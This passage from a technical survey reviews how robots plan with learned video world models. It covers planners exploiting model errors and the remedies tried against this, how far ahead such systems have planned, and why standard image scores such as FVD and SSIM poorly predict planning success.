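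The effect also appeared outside Wall. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. The other six failed at most 8% of them, and two of those six failed none. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the planner ended up failing 16% of the problems solved earlier, but success fell only from 68% to 64%.

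Replanning can hide such failures. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from where it ended up. Tian and colleagues measured 88% success after the second plan. A second plan may not help a robot that has already knocked over a cup.

### Is exploitation avoidable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) approaches the question mathematically. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, of a policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its value under a model $T'$. The pair is exploitable if the set of available policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

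$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

In other words, the model ranks two policies the wrong way round.

According to the theorem, the pair $T$ and $T'$ is always exploitable if three conditions hold. First, the set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some randomised policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Second, neither $T$ nor $T'$ may give every policy the same value. Third, the two must not rank all the policies identically. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent exploitation, because those sets still contain open sets.

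The proof compares the gradients of the true value and the model's value with respect to the policy. Suppose one small change to a policy raises its true value at a rate of 1 and another has no effect, while the model's estimates of these rates are 1 and 0.1. Reducing the first by 0.05 units and increasing the second by 1 unit lowers the true value by 0.05 but raises the model's value by 0.05, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. Such pairs can be avoided only if the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy. The paper proves that the two rankings are then identical, using the fact that each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

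The theorem proves less about a particular robot than the title suggests. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the difference will matter. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, whereas a robot arm moves continuously and its camera captures only part of the scene. CEM compares a finite list of action sequences, which contains no open set, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The paper offers no general guarantee that finite lists are safe, and it gives a counterexample to the most natural such guarantee.

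Accurate next-state prediction does limit how large a reversal can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's next-state probabilities are within 0.01 of the truth in total variation, then at effective horizons of up to 11 steps, the model's values and the true values cannot rank two plans in opposite orders with both gaps larger than 1. Like the simulation lemma, this bound relies on total variation, so it is hard to use for images.

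### Keeping plans close to familiar actions

The simplest defence is to limit the actions that the planner may try. Ebert and colleagues' early visual MPC set a separate range for each number in an action. This excludes movements that are too large, but still allows unfamiliar combinations of numbers. For example, the recordings might include fast movements and closed grippers, but never a fast movement with a closed gripper.

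Tian and colleagues tested such a limit and several other remedies. The table gives the percentage of problems that CEM's final plan solved without replanning. TwoRoom is another task with a door between two rooms.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Three times as many candidates | 45 | 59 | 76 |
| Stopping early | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Actions limited to the recorded range | 52 | 61 | 70 |
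| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61 | – | – |
| Checking actions against predicted states | 76 | 79 | 81 |

Limiting the actions helped on Wall, where the search relied on oversized actions, but not on the other tasks. In the cube task, only 3% of the actions were outside the range even without the limit. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

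The method in the last row uses a small extra network that estimates, from two successive predicted states, the total action that should have connected them. A plan scores worse if its actions do not match this estimate. The method adds at most 3.1% to planning time and needs no change to the world model. It gave no significant benefit for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and the success rates of some of them fell, in one case from 67% to 52%.

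Restricting the search to actions like those in the recordings also rules out any actions the recordings lack. Ebert and colleagues found that random arm movements rarely picked anything up, so a model trained on them would predict grasps imprecisely and a search would rarely find one. After they added a reflex that closed the gripper whenever the wrist came near the table, about 20% of the recordings with rigid objects included some kind of grasp.

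Another option is to start from a policy that already performs the task fairly well. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) let such a policy control a simulated arm until a second network detected that it had stopped making progress. The planner then took the policy's next ten actions and searched among variations on them, leaving the gripper commands unchanged. The rest of each sequence consisted of 60 numbers, but recorded sequences varied mostly along 13 combinations of these numbers, so the planner varied only those combinations.

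Over 3,000 trials on ten tasks, the planner raised the success rate from the policy's 72.6% to 81.5%. It succeeded in 369 trials that the policy would have failed and failed in 102 that the policy would have completed. On one task, the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle when the grasps actually failed, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over. When Crosby and colleagues replaced the 13 combinations with generic smooth noise, success on four of the tasks fell by 4.7 points, though some of the drop may reflect a less efficient search rather than more exploitation of prediction errors. On a real arm opening a lunchbox, the method raised the success rate from 40% (over 120 trials) to 60% (over 50 trials).

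The drawback is that someone must first train a reasonable policy, and the planner can only make small corrections to its actions. If the task needs a completely different approach, the search will not find it.

### Penalising disagreement

A planner can also run each plan through several separately trained models and penalize the plan when their predictions differ. Suppose three models predict that one push will leave the cup 4, 5 and 6 pixels from its destination, and that another will leave it 0, 1 and 8 pixels away. The averages are 5 and 3, so a planner that uses only averages picks the second push. If it adds the standard deviation of the predictions to each average, the totals are 5.8 and 6.6, and it picks the first.

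Averaging alone helps when the models' errors are independent, since four models halve the typical error. Nagabandi and colleagues scored plans for their robot hand by the average over an ensemble. *MOPO* (2020), which trains a controller on recorded data, subtracts a penalty from the reward instead. Penalties based on disagreement between models and on each model's estimate of its variance both worked much better than no penalty. The variance estimate worked better on tasks that led away from the recorded data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020) applied the disagreement penalty to latent models learned from camera images.

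However, models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If all three wrongly predict that a push will succeed, their predictions agree and the penalty is zero. This may be why the penalty on Wall recovered only about half of the success lost to the faulty positions, though Tian and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Penalizing uncertain plans can also exclude ones worth trying. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead gives uncertain plans a bonus, because a robot looking for a fridge it can't yet see has to move somewhere unfamiliar. The bonus was particularly useful when the distance to the goal gave the planner little guidance.

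Ensembles also require a lot of compute. Tian, Finn and Wu could run one in their 2023 benchmark of video prediction, but current video models often have billions of parameters, and each model added to an ensemble increases the compute needed for every rollout.

### Confidence estimates from the video model

It takes less computation to have one video model estimate its own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to a diffusion video model. For each small piece of the compressed video, this network estimates the probability $q$ that the prediction is within a chosen error limit. In one version, the training loss is $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the piece was within the limit and 0 if not. This loss is lowest on average when $q$ equals the true probability, for the same reason that squared error leads an image model to draw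 two half-bright cups.

On recordings of real robot arms, the estimates were well calibrated, so pieces with a stated 80% probability of being within the limit were within it about 80% of the time. The confidence maps also marked objects that the model had wrongly added to its predictions, such as a carrot in the gripper. Mei and colleagues then recorded 50 movements of a real arm under unfamiliar conditions, including new lighting and added clutter, and the maps again marked many of the regions that the model had predicted wrongly.

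Calibration is not enough for choosing between plans, however. A network that assigns 80% confidence to every piece is calibrated if 80% of the pieces are correct, but its confidence scores don't distinguish good plans from bad ones. Mei and colleagues report real but weak correlations between confidence and error, −0.37 for a version with one fixed error limit and −0.17 for a version that accepts any limit. The theoretical guarantee also holds only for situations like those in the training data, and the experiments tested the predictions rather than a planner that used them.

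Searching for a plan makes the problem harder because it selects plans whose predictions look right. Tian and colleagues tried to use the predicted states to separate failing plans from successful ones. They measured how often a random failing plan got a worse score than a random successful one, which would be 50% by guessing. Using the predicted cost as the score gave 51% on Wall and 55% on the cube task. The best of several measures of unfamiliarity gave 56% and 63%. They did not test a trained confidence network like that of Mei and colleagues, which might do better.

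*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures instead of good plans. For a given sequence of actions, it adjusts the random noise that a diffusion model starts from until the video shows a failure, such as spilled coffee beans, while keeping the noise statistically ordinary. The share of real failures detected in advance rose from 54% to 94%. That test used only recordings of failures, so it did not measure false alarms on manipulation tasks. When Seo and colleagues gave less weight in training to movements that could fail in this way, a robot policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

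The method can find only failures that the model can generate. A driving model with no collisions in its training data did not produce any, even when steered toward them. Each video also takes several minutes to generate, which is far too slow for a planner that must compare hundreds of plans before the arm moves.

### Learning from executed plans

The most direct remedy is to carry out the chosen plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. If the planner chose a plan because an error made it look better than it was, carrying it out provides the example that the training data lacked. Nagabandi and colleagues used this method with a robot hand, alternating between planning and retraining. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly corrects the trajectories that its planner produces and trains the model on them, so that the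 training data include the unfamiliar states the planner reaches.

Retraining helps only if the new data contain the right information. When Tian and colleagues gave the Wall model extra training on the original faulty positions, it solved 42% of 50 problems, compared with 84% after the same training on corrected positions. Kim and colleagues note that training a model on videos it generated adds no evidence about the world.

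Kim and colleagues also try to collect only the data they need. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with each fixed action and subtracts an allowance from the predicted advantage. The allowance is larger when the model's error is larger and when the actions are rarer in the recordings. If the subtraction removes the advantage and the actions are rare, the robot should try them. With 10,000 recorded clips, ten possible actions and a typical setting of the method, an action might need to make up 1% of the clips, so one that never occurred would be 100 clips short.

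In a simulated block-pushing task, decisions that passed this test had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that did not. Video quality did not separate good decisions from bad ones. But each plan was a single action held for the whole video, so there were few combinations to cover. Longer plans with a new action at every step have far more combinations than a robot could ever try.

Executing doubtful plans also takes robot time and can break things. One round of retraining is rarely enough, because the retrained model makes different errors, and the next search will select for those.

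## How far ahead have robots planned with predicted video?

Robots that plan with predicted video have mostly planned 3 to 16 steps ahead. They completed longer tasks by replanning from new observations, or with help from a policy that could already do much of the task. One system has planned up to 300 steps ahead, about a minute of movement, but its success rates come from tests inside its own world model. The main comparisons kept the planning horizon fixed, so they show which horizons have worked but not the horizon at which prediction becomes too inaccurate to use.

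### Three steps in 2016

Finn and Levine's robot, which learned from 50,000 recorded pushes, planned 3 steps (about 800 milliseconds) ahead in images of 64 by 64 pixels. It chose a new action roughly every 200 milliseconds. To keep the search that fast, the planner held one command constant over the three steps. Finn and Levine say that computing power limited both the horizon and the replanning rate, so the 3-step horizon is not evidence that predictions of a fourth step would have been too inaccurate to use.

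Researchers tested the robot on ten pushing tasks with objects it had not seen before and measured how far each marked point ended up from its goal.

| Method | Mean final distance (pixels) |
|---|---|
| Starting distance | 5.10 |
| Random actions | 4.05 |
| Move the gripper to the goal | 3.79 |
| Move the gripper in the direction the object should go, with feedback | 3.19 |
| Visual MPC | 2.52 |

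The best baseline, with 3.19 pixels, tracked the object after every step but predicted nothing, so the difference of 0.67 pixels roughly measures what prediction added to feedback. That difference is only about one standard error over ten tasks, because the results varied by 1.1 pixels for visual MPC and 1.7 for the baseline. Even random actions brought the objects a pixel closer on average.

The robot could also rotate objects, which the baselines had no way to plan. Finn and Levine marked both ends of an object and specified that the ends should move in opposite directions, and the planner found pushes against one end. It sometimes misjudged these pushes. In one trial, the arm pushed an empty bottle too close to its centre of mass, and the bottle slid without turning.

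### Longer pushes in 2017

A year later, Ebert and colleagues gave a robot 20 pushing tasks in which the objects started roughly 24 to 31 pixels from their goals, about five times as far as in 2016. They had trained their models on 15-step sequences. They compared models with and without access to the first real frame. They also compared the original score, which was the probability that the marked point reaches its goal, with the expected distance to the goal. The table shows how many pixels closer to its goal the object ended up.

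| Model and score | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, probability score | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Older model, distance score | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Model with first frame, distance score | 12.4 | 7.7 |

With the same prediction model, changing the score nearly tripled progress on familiar objects and quadrupled it on new ones. Changing the model made no clear difference, because nothing was hidden in these tasks. Results varied a lot between tasks, by 9 to 14 pixels, but the effect of the score was large. A good part of the older system's trouble with distant goals must have come from how it scored predictions rather than from the predictions themselves.

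Ebert and colleagues describe two main ways the system still failed. Sometimes the search found no action sequence that moved the object closer to a distant goal, though sampling more sequences fixed this in some cases. At other times, the predicted position drifted off the object. The system had no feedback to correct this because each new plan took the object's position from the previous plan's prediction.

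### Losing track of the object

In *Robustness via Retrying* (2018), Ebert, Dasari and colleagues had a robot plan 15 steps ahead in trials of up to 50 steps. Each plan consisted of five separate actions, each described by four numbers and repeated for three steps. The planner scored 800 candidate plans before every step.

The robot pushed new objects an average of 15 cm in 15 arrangements and 30 cm in 20 others. Ebert and colleagues compared three ways of locating the object at the start of each new plan. The first reused the video model's prediction from the previous step. The second used an ordinary tracker from a software library. The third used a network, trained on the robot's own recordings, that matched the current camera image to the start and goal images.

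| Source of the object's position | 15 cm pushes | 30 cm pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Video model's earlier prediction | 83% | 20% |
| Ordinary tracker | 83% | 45% |
| Learned matching to real images | 83% | 66% |

All three versions planned to the same depth with the same kind of video model. They differed in how much error carried over from one plan to the next. Suppose each one-step prediction puts the object 0.3 pixels too far left. Over a single 15-step rollout, this adds up to 4.5 pixels. If each new plan starts with the error left by the last, the total reaches 15 pixels by step 50. By then the marked point may lie on bare table, where no push can move it.

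The drop from 83% to 20% therefore comes from error that compounds across successive plans rather than within a single plan. Once the robot located the object in real images, the same 15-step predictions were good enough for two thirds of the long pushes. The experiment does not show whether 5 or 30 steps would have worked better.

The identical results on short pushes are less informative than they look. A trial counted as a success if the object ended within 15 pixels of its goal, which Ebert and colleagues put at about 7.5 cm in *Visual Foresight*. On a 15 cm push, the robot could succeed by moving the object half the distance. The long pushes are a better test, though a small one. With about 20 trials per method, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 20% and 66%, but it could explain the gap between 45% and 66%. (Neither 83% of 15 nor 66% of 20 is a whole number, so the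 robot may have tried some arrangements more than once.)

Ebert and colleagues also tested 50 block-pushing tasks in simulation, where they could give the planner the block's true position for comparison. Learned matching did far better than carrying predictions forward and came fairly close to the result with true positions.

Good tracking also let the robot recover from mistakes. In one trial, it lost hold of an object it was pushing, then grasped it and pulled it to the goal. In another, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper and the robot picked it up again. When the robot could both push and grasp, it mostly grasped, and the ordinary tracker did about as well as the learned matching.

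*Visual Foresight* also tested a single model on 16 tasks, ten that involved pushing or grasping objects and six that involved folding cloth. Visual MPC brought the marked point within 15 pixels of the goal in 12 of the 16. A scripted controller, which grasped at the marked point, lifted and moved straight to the goal, did so in 3. It succeeded on some of the cloth tasks and failed on almost all the others.

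The script ran without feedback, so visual MPC ran without tracking to match it. The predictions were therefore good enough to guide many short tasks without tracking. But the script is a weak baseline because it makes the same movement whatever the object is. Ebert and colleagues describe the tasks as of medium duration, usually involving one or two objects, and call longer-term planning an open problem.

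### Ranking a policy's suggestions

Diffusion video models predict sharper video than earlier models, but each rollout takes much longer to compute. Several newer systems therefore compare far fewer plans and use a policy to generate them. This is usually a diffusion policy, a network trained to imitate demonstrations. It turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, so it can produce a different sequence each time.

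Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*, call their version generative predictive control. The policy generates sequences of 16 actions, the video model predicts the frames one at a time, and a third network scores the outcome. The robot carries out about 9 actions before it plans again. The planner can use the best sequence unchanged, or first improve it by calculating how small changes in the actions would affect the score. For the second option, Qi and colleagues had to hold the video model's random noise constant, because otherwise the noise also changed the score from one calculation to the next.

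Their main test is Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target of the same shape. The score is the area where block and target overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If half the block lies on the target, the score is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The table gives average scores over 100 starting positions.

| Method | Overlap score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
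| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.5 |
| Best of 50 suggestions | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| Best of 100 suggestions | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| One suggestion, 25 improvement steps | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| Ten suggestions, 25 improvement steps each | 0.882 | 374.1 |

Planning helps, but it is slow. An attempt of 250 steps takes about 28 decisions, and the best method needs nearly three hours of computing per attempt. A simulator can pause during that time, but real objects may keep moving. On a real robot, Qi and colleagues report about 3 seconds per decision when the planner only ranks suggestions. Video prediction takes 90–95% of the computing time. Since this model generates frames one after another, doubling the horizon would roughly double the prediction time, even if the predictions stayed accurate.

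Qi and colleagues also tried planning without the policy on the same task, using CEM, MPPI and a plain gradient search, and all three had success rates below 0.2. The policy narrows the search from all possible plans of 16 planar movements, each with 32 numbers, to at most 100 suggestions. Because it learned from complete demonstrations, its suggestions also tend to suit the rest of the task, including the part that a 16-step rollout does not reach, so the planner only has to choose between sensible next moves. The comparison does not show which kind of help matters more, or whether the unaided searches failed because they were too small or because they exploited errors in the model.

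In *IRASim*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues used a similar method with a different video model. On recordings of real robots, IRASim generates 15 frames per pass and makes longer videos by starting each new pass from the last predicted frame. For Push-T, a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations generated up to 50 candidate action sequences. IRASim predicted a video for each, and a separate network estimated the overlap score from the last frame.

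Zhu and colleagues varied both the number of suggestions and the video model's training data. Besides the demonstrations, the model could learn from recordings of the policy's own attempts, including failures. Without planning, the policy averaged an overlap score of 0.637 over 100 trials. The table shows the average scores with planning, by the number of recorded attempts in the training data.

| Suggestions | No attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts | 500 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
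|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.679 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.907 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.572 | 0.878 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.418 | 0.888 | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.961 |

The best result, 0.961, corresponds to the block covering about 98% of the target, compared with 78% for the policy alone. In the column without recorded attempts, where the video model was trained only on successful demonstrations, choosing from 50 suggestions was much worse than taking the first one. This looks like model exploitation, even though every suggestion came from a reasonable policy. A model trained without examples of failed pushes may well predict that a bad push succeeds. However, the recorded attempts were also used to train the scoring network, so the video model may not be the only cause.

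IRASim did considerably better than generative predictive control, 0.961 against 0.698, when both chose from 50 suggestions made by policies of almost equal quality. The amount of robot data can't explain this, because Qi and colleagues used more for generative predictive control, with 500 demonstrations and 3,000 recordings of random disturbances. IRASim started from a pretrained video generator, predicts the frames of a clip together, and was trained on the kind of actions it later had to rank. Any of these could account for the difference.

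Zhu and colleagues also planned on a real arm without a trained policy. They sampled 50 target points from a sphere around the gripper, predicted a video of the movement to each one, and chose the movement whose last predicted frame best matched a goal image. They tried two ways of comparing the images.

| Task | Random choice | Features from a standard image network | Pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
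| Close a drawer | 20% | 60% | 87% |
| Put a mandarin on a green plate | 7% | 73% | 80% |
| Put a mandarin on a red plate | 13% | 60% | 87% |

All nine figures are consistent with 15 trials each. Each plan was a single target point, so the search was tiny, but it was enough for these tasks. Both planning columns used the same video model, so the difference between them comes from the goal score. Pixel difference did better, although Ebert and colleagues had warned that it rewards a planner for matching the arm's position. In these tasks the object probably moves with the arm, which would make the arm's position a good guide to success.

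### Plans of up to 300 steps

Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlanner*, planned much further ahead. Their plans for pushing a T-shaped block to the centre of a board ran from 80 to 300 steps of just under 0.2 seconds each, or roughly 15 seconds to a minute. They recorded about four hours of a person steering a robot arm at random and trained three models on the recordings: a diffusion video model, a policy that imitates the random play, and an optional reward model.

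The planner builds a tree. Its root is the current camera image, each branch is a short sequence of actions suggested by the play policy, and each new node is the predicted image at the end of that sequence. To decide which branch to explore next, the planner computes

$$\frac{V}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

for every branch, where $V$ is the total reward found along it so far, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $c$ sets how much to favour unfamiliar branches. Suppose $c$ = 1 and the parent has had 10 visits. A branch with 8 visits and an average reward of 0.6 scores 1.14, and one with 2 visits and an average of 0.4 scores 1.47, so the planner explores the second. This lets it spend most of its effort on promising routes without abandoning the others too early. Because the branches come from the play policy, the actions stay close to those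 in the video model's training data.

Khorrambakht and colleagues compared the planner with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, using the video model in place of the real world so that every method had identical starts. In 100 trials from random starting positions, the planner brought the block within 5 cm of the centre, with a rotation error below 0.3 radians, in 92% of cases with the learned reward and 81% with a geometric one. The diffusion policy succeeded in 70%. Unlike the diffusion policy, the planner chose its actions by searching this same video model, so it could count as successful by exploiting the model's errors.

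The scoring rule adds to the problem. The planner estimates a branch's value by running several random rollouts and keeping the best result. This makes sense for randomness that comes from the policy, because the robot can choose to repeat a good sequence of actions. But the rest of the randomness comes from the video model, so a branch can score well because the block happened to slide the right way in one sampled future, even though the robot can't choose how the block slides.

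On the real robot, the long plan served as a route to follow. A second planner used the same video model to look only 0.8 seconds ahead and search for actions that would keep the camera image close to the planned one. After the arm had moved for 0.4 seconds, the system took a new picture and searched again. If the scene strayed too far from the plan, the system built a new tree, which took just under five minutes on average. Khorrambakht and colleagues illustrate this with three runs from different starting positions but give no success rate for the real arm. Their results show that a search can find minute-long plans within a video model, and that a robot can follow some of them with frequent correction.

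The same system planned how to push a flexible chain into a given shape. Khorrambakht and colleagues took start and goal images from recordings, and the planned final shape matched the goal less well when the two images were further apart in time. This test also took place inside the model, so the decline must come from the search, the reward or the model's failure to preserve the chain's length and width. It can't come from differences between the predicted motion and that of a real chain.

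### Turning predicted video into actions

All the planners above start from candidate actions and predict what each would look like. The survey by Mei and colleagues contrasts them with systems that first generate a video of the task going well, usually from a written instruction, and then work out which actions would produce it. These systems don't search through hundreds of predicted futures, so they avoid selecting one that looks good only because of a prediction error. But the basic method has no way to reject a generated video that shows a poor approach.

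LingBot-VA, described by Li, Zhang and colleagues in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, predicts four compressed frames at a time and derives 16 actions from them. Each cycle takes about half a second to compute, which supports about 32 actions per second, so each predicted clip covers only about half a second of movement. After the robot carries out the actions, the system replaces the predicted frames in its memory with the real camera images, so each new prediction starts from what actually happened.

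Li and colleagues tested the system on six real tasks, including making breakfast, inserting tubes and folding clothes, with 50 demonstrations and 20 trials for each. It completed 59.2% of the trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions. In a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, success fell from 92.9% to 48.3% when the system chose actions without first predicting video. So half a second of predicted video can be very useful, even in tasks that last far longer.

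Part of the reason is memory. In one test, the robot had to wipe a plate exactly six times. A half-second clip is too short to show how many wipes are done, but LingBot-VA also had stored images of the earlier wipes, and it did much better than π0.5. Li and colleagues warn that this reliance on history may lower performance if a person undoes some of the robot's progress.

The predicted frames don't have to be fully denoised. In simulation, cutting the number of denoising steps from 25 to 15 left the success rate unchanged at 92.9%, and the real robot used only 5. The network that derives the actions was trained on partly noisy frames, and it apparently relies more on where objects are moving than on what they look like.

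VERA, from *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), keeps the two stages separate. A video model with 14 billion parameters generates the plan without any information about actions, and a second network translates it for a particular robot. For each pixel $p$ of an image $o$, this network estimates a matrix $J$ that relates a small change in the robot's command, $\delta a$, to the resulting movement of the pixel:

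$$\delta p = J(p, o)\,\delta a$$

An optical-flow program measures how far each pixel moves between two predicted frames, and the system solves for the command that best explains all these movements together. If turning one joint by a degree moves the gripper 4 pixels to the right, and the gripper moves 8 pixels to the right in the video, the command is to turn the joint about 2 degrees.

This translation step was a major bottleneck. With the matrix method, a simulated arm succeeded in 94% of trials and a simulated hand with 16 joints turned a cube in 70%. With an ordinary network that maps a pair of frames directly to an action, both rates were zero. On Push-T, where the actions are much simpler, the gap was smaller, at 92.5% for the matrix method and 74.4% for the network. A robot can therefore fail even when the predicted video is good, because it can't reproduce the movements shown.

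VERA generates more frames than it uses. The robot carries out the actions for the first part of each clip, adds the new camera images to its history and generates another clip. Using more of each clip makes movement smoother and spreads the computation for generating it over more actions, but also gives the robot more time to drift from the plan.

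## Does a more accurate video model give better plans?

A more accurate video model does not reliably give better plans. When researchers kept the planner fixed and swapped only the video model, some models with better image scores led to much worse plans. A planner needs a model that ranks candidate actions correctly, but the usual scores measure how closely predicted frames resemble real ones. Models that predict features instead of images can show the same mismatch between prediction scores and plan quality.

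### What the image scores measure

Squared error, like PSNR, compares a predicted frame with the real one pixel by pixel. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels. LPIPS runs both frames through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. FVD compares the overall statistics of real and generated clips, using features from a video network. *WoVR* (2026) gives the formula as

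$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features, $r$ stands for real clips and $g$ for generated ones.

None of these scores measures whether the model ranks actions correctly. Suppose a 64-by-64-pixel image shows a white cup, 6 pixels square, on a black table, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A push moves the cup to a new place. One model leaves the cup where it was but predicts everything else correctly. It gets 36 pixels wrong at the old place and 36 at the new one, for a total squared error of 72. A second model moves the cup correctly but gets the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.15, for a total of about 92. The first model has the lower error, but it is useless for planning because it predicts that the push does nothing.

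FVD can also miss a more serious fault, predicted videos that don't match their actions. If we shuffle a perfect set of predicted videos so that each action sequence gets another sequence's video, the means and covariances stay the same and FVD is still zero, but a planner using these videos would choose at random. SSIM and LPIPS would detect the shuffling because they compare each predicted frame with the real frame for the same actions. But they average over the whole image, and the table fills most of a tabletop image, so errors in the objects on it can have little effect on the score.

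The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore calls such scores necessary but insufficient. It says they don't measure action alignment, which is whether the model predicts the consequences of the particular action it receives.

*GroundedDream* (2026) includes a metric that comes closer to what a planner needs. The world model generates a video for each of 500 recorded action sequences, of which 284 succeeded in a simulator and 216 failed, and a reward model scores the videos. The metric is the share of the 61,344 success–failure pairs in which the successful sequence gets the higher score. Ties count half, so guessing gives 50%. This tests ranking directly, but on recorded actions rather than actions chosen by a search.

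### A benchmark that changes only the video model

The main controlled study of pixel models is VP², the 2023 benchmark by Tian, Finn and Wu. It fixes everything about the planning system except the video model. In one simulated setting, a robot pushes a large cube, a small cube, a cylinder or a sphere across a table. In the other, at a desk, it presses one of three buttons, opens a drawer or a sliding panel, or pushes an upright or flat block off the edge. These 11 task types have 310 instances, each with its own starting scene and goal image. The goal images come from movements the simulated robot made, so every goal is reachable.

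Each model receives 2 frames and predicts 10. The planner, a version of MPPI, compares 200 candidate action sequences (800 for the drawer and the panel), executes one action and plans again. It scores candidates by pixel difference. For the desk tasks, it also uses the output of a network trained to recognise success. The training data are 50,000 scripted pushes in random directions and 5,000 noisy scripted attempts at each desk task.

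To get models with different image scores, Tian and colleagues trained two networks in three ways each. One was FitVid, a large video model from 2021, and the other was SVG', a modified version of Denton and Fergus's SVG. Each learned from squared error alone, or with a light or heavy extra penalty for a poor LPIPS score. These are four of the results for the pushing tasks:

| Model and training | FVD (lower is better) | LPIPS × 100 (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Success |
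|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid, squared error | 30.7 | 3.4 | 87.8 | 65% |
| FitVid, light penalty | 18.0 | 2.8 | 89.3 | 67% |
| FitVid, heavy penalty | 24.3 | 4.1 | 84.6 | 35% |
| SVG', squared error | 51.7 | 5.1 | 82.7 | 80% |

The heavy penalty improved FitVid's FVD from 30.7 to 24.3 but cut its success rate from 65% to 35%. FitVid's LPIPS and SSIM scores got worse, so anyone checking them would have avoided the bad model. But those two scores would not have helped in choosing between the two networks, because all three scores rank SVG' last of the four models even though it planned best. The heavy penalty also cut the success rate of SVG' from 80% to 37%.

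How well a score predicts success also depends on the task:

| Model and training | Upright block: FVD | Upright block: success | Sliding panel: FVD | Sliding panel: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid, squared error | 20.5 | 50% | 15.1 | 38% |
| FitVid, light penalty | 9.8 | 75% | 10.2 | 36% |
| FitVid, heavy penalty | 7.3 | 83% | 9.8 | 13% |
| SVG', squared error | 18.3 | 47% | 22.5 | 58% |
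| SVG', light penalty | 11.0 | 68% | 4.9 | 10% |
| SVG', heavy penalty | 18.9 | 20% | 22.6 | 10% |

For the upright block task, ranking the models by FVD gives nearly the same order as ranking them by planning success. For the panel task, the model with by far the best FVD succeeded only 10% of the time, and the model with the highest success rate had almost the worst FVD.

Tian and colleagues show one way this can happen. In a sharp predicted video, the panel slides open by itself while the gripper is elsewhere. The frames look realistic and may even match the recordings well, since the panel opened in many of them. But if the model predicts that the panel will open whatever the robot does, a plan that never touches it scores as well as one that pulls it. A blurrier model that moves the panel only when the gripper pulls it would be much more useful for planning.

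The comparison is narrow, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated scenes are simple and all the models predict them fairly well, so the image scores measure only small differences between them. A model that failed to draw the robot at all would score badly and plan badly, so the scores are a reasonable way to reject poor models, though they are unreliable for choosing among good ones.

### Size, data and computing time

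The benchmark also includes a perfect-model test, in which the planner uses the simulator in place of a video model. Tian and colleagues compared five learned models with it: FitVid, SVG', a diffusion model called MCVD, a transformer, and a model that tracks a set of key points. The learned models came close to the simulator when the robot had to press the blue button, but fell well short on the pushing tasks and the other desk tasks.

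Since the planner and the goal score were the same, better prediction would have closed those gaps. But Tian and colleagues had tuned the planner's settings for the simulator, and other settings might suit an imperfect model better. They also tried other search methods with SVG' on the pushing tasks and found that the choice of search mattered about as much as the choice of video model. CEM with added gradient steps succeeded 87% of the time, and a purely gradient-based method succeeded 48% of the time.

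On the pushing tasks, success showed no strong trend with model size, across versions of FitVid from 2.3 million to 302 million parameters and versions of SVG' from 21.5 million to 325 million. Tian and colleagues suspect that the largest FitVid overfits to the action sequences in its training data. More data helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off as the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 recordings. The recordings all came from one pushing script, so additional ones may have contained few new kinds of action.

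They also trained ensembles of four models and penalised plans on which the four disagreed. This slightly improved success with the upright block, made no clear difference for the green button and slightly lowered success with the panel. With only two runs of each, the results are weak evidence about whether this approach helps.

Computing time varied far more than success did. These are the times to predict 10 frames for 200 candidates on one graphics card:

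| Model | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FitVid, smallest | 2.3 million | 0.3 s |
| FitVid, small | 6.5 million | 0.5 s |
| SVG', standard | 83 million | 1.2 s |
| FitVid, full | 302 million | 5.6 s |
| MCVD (diffusion) | 56 million | 220 s |

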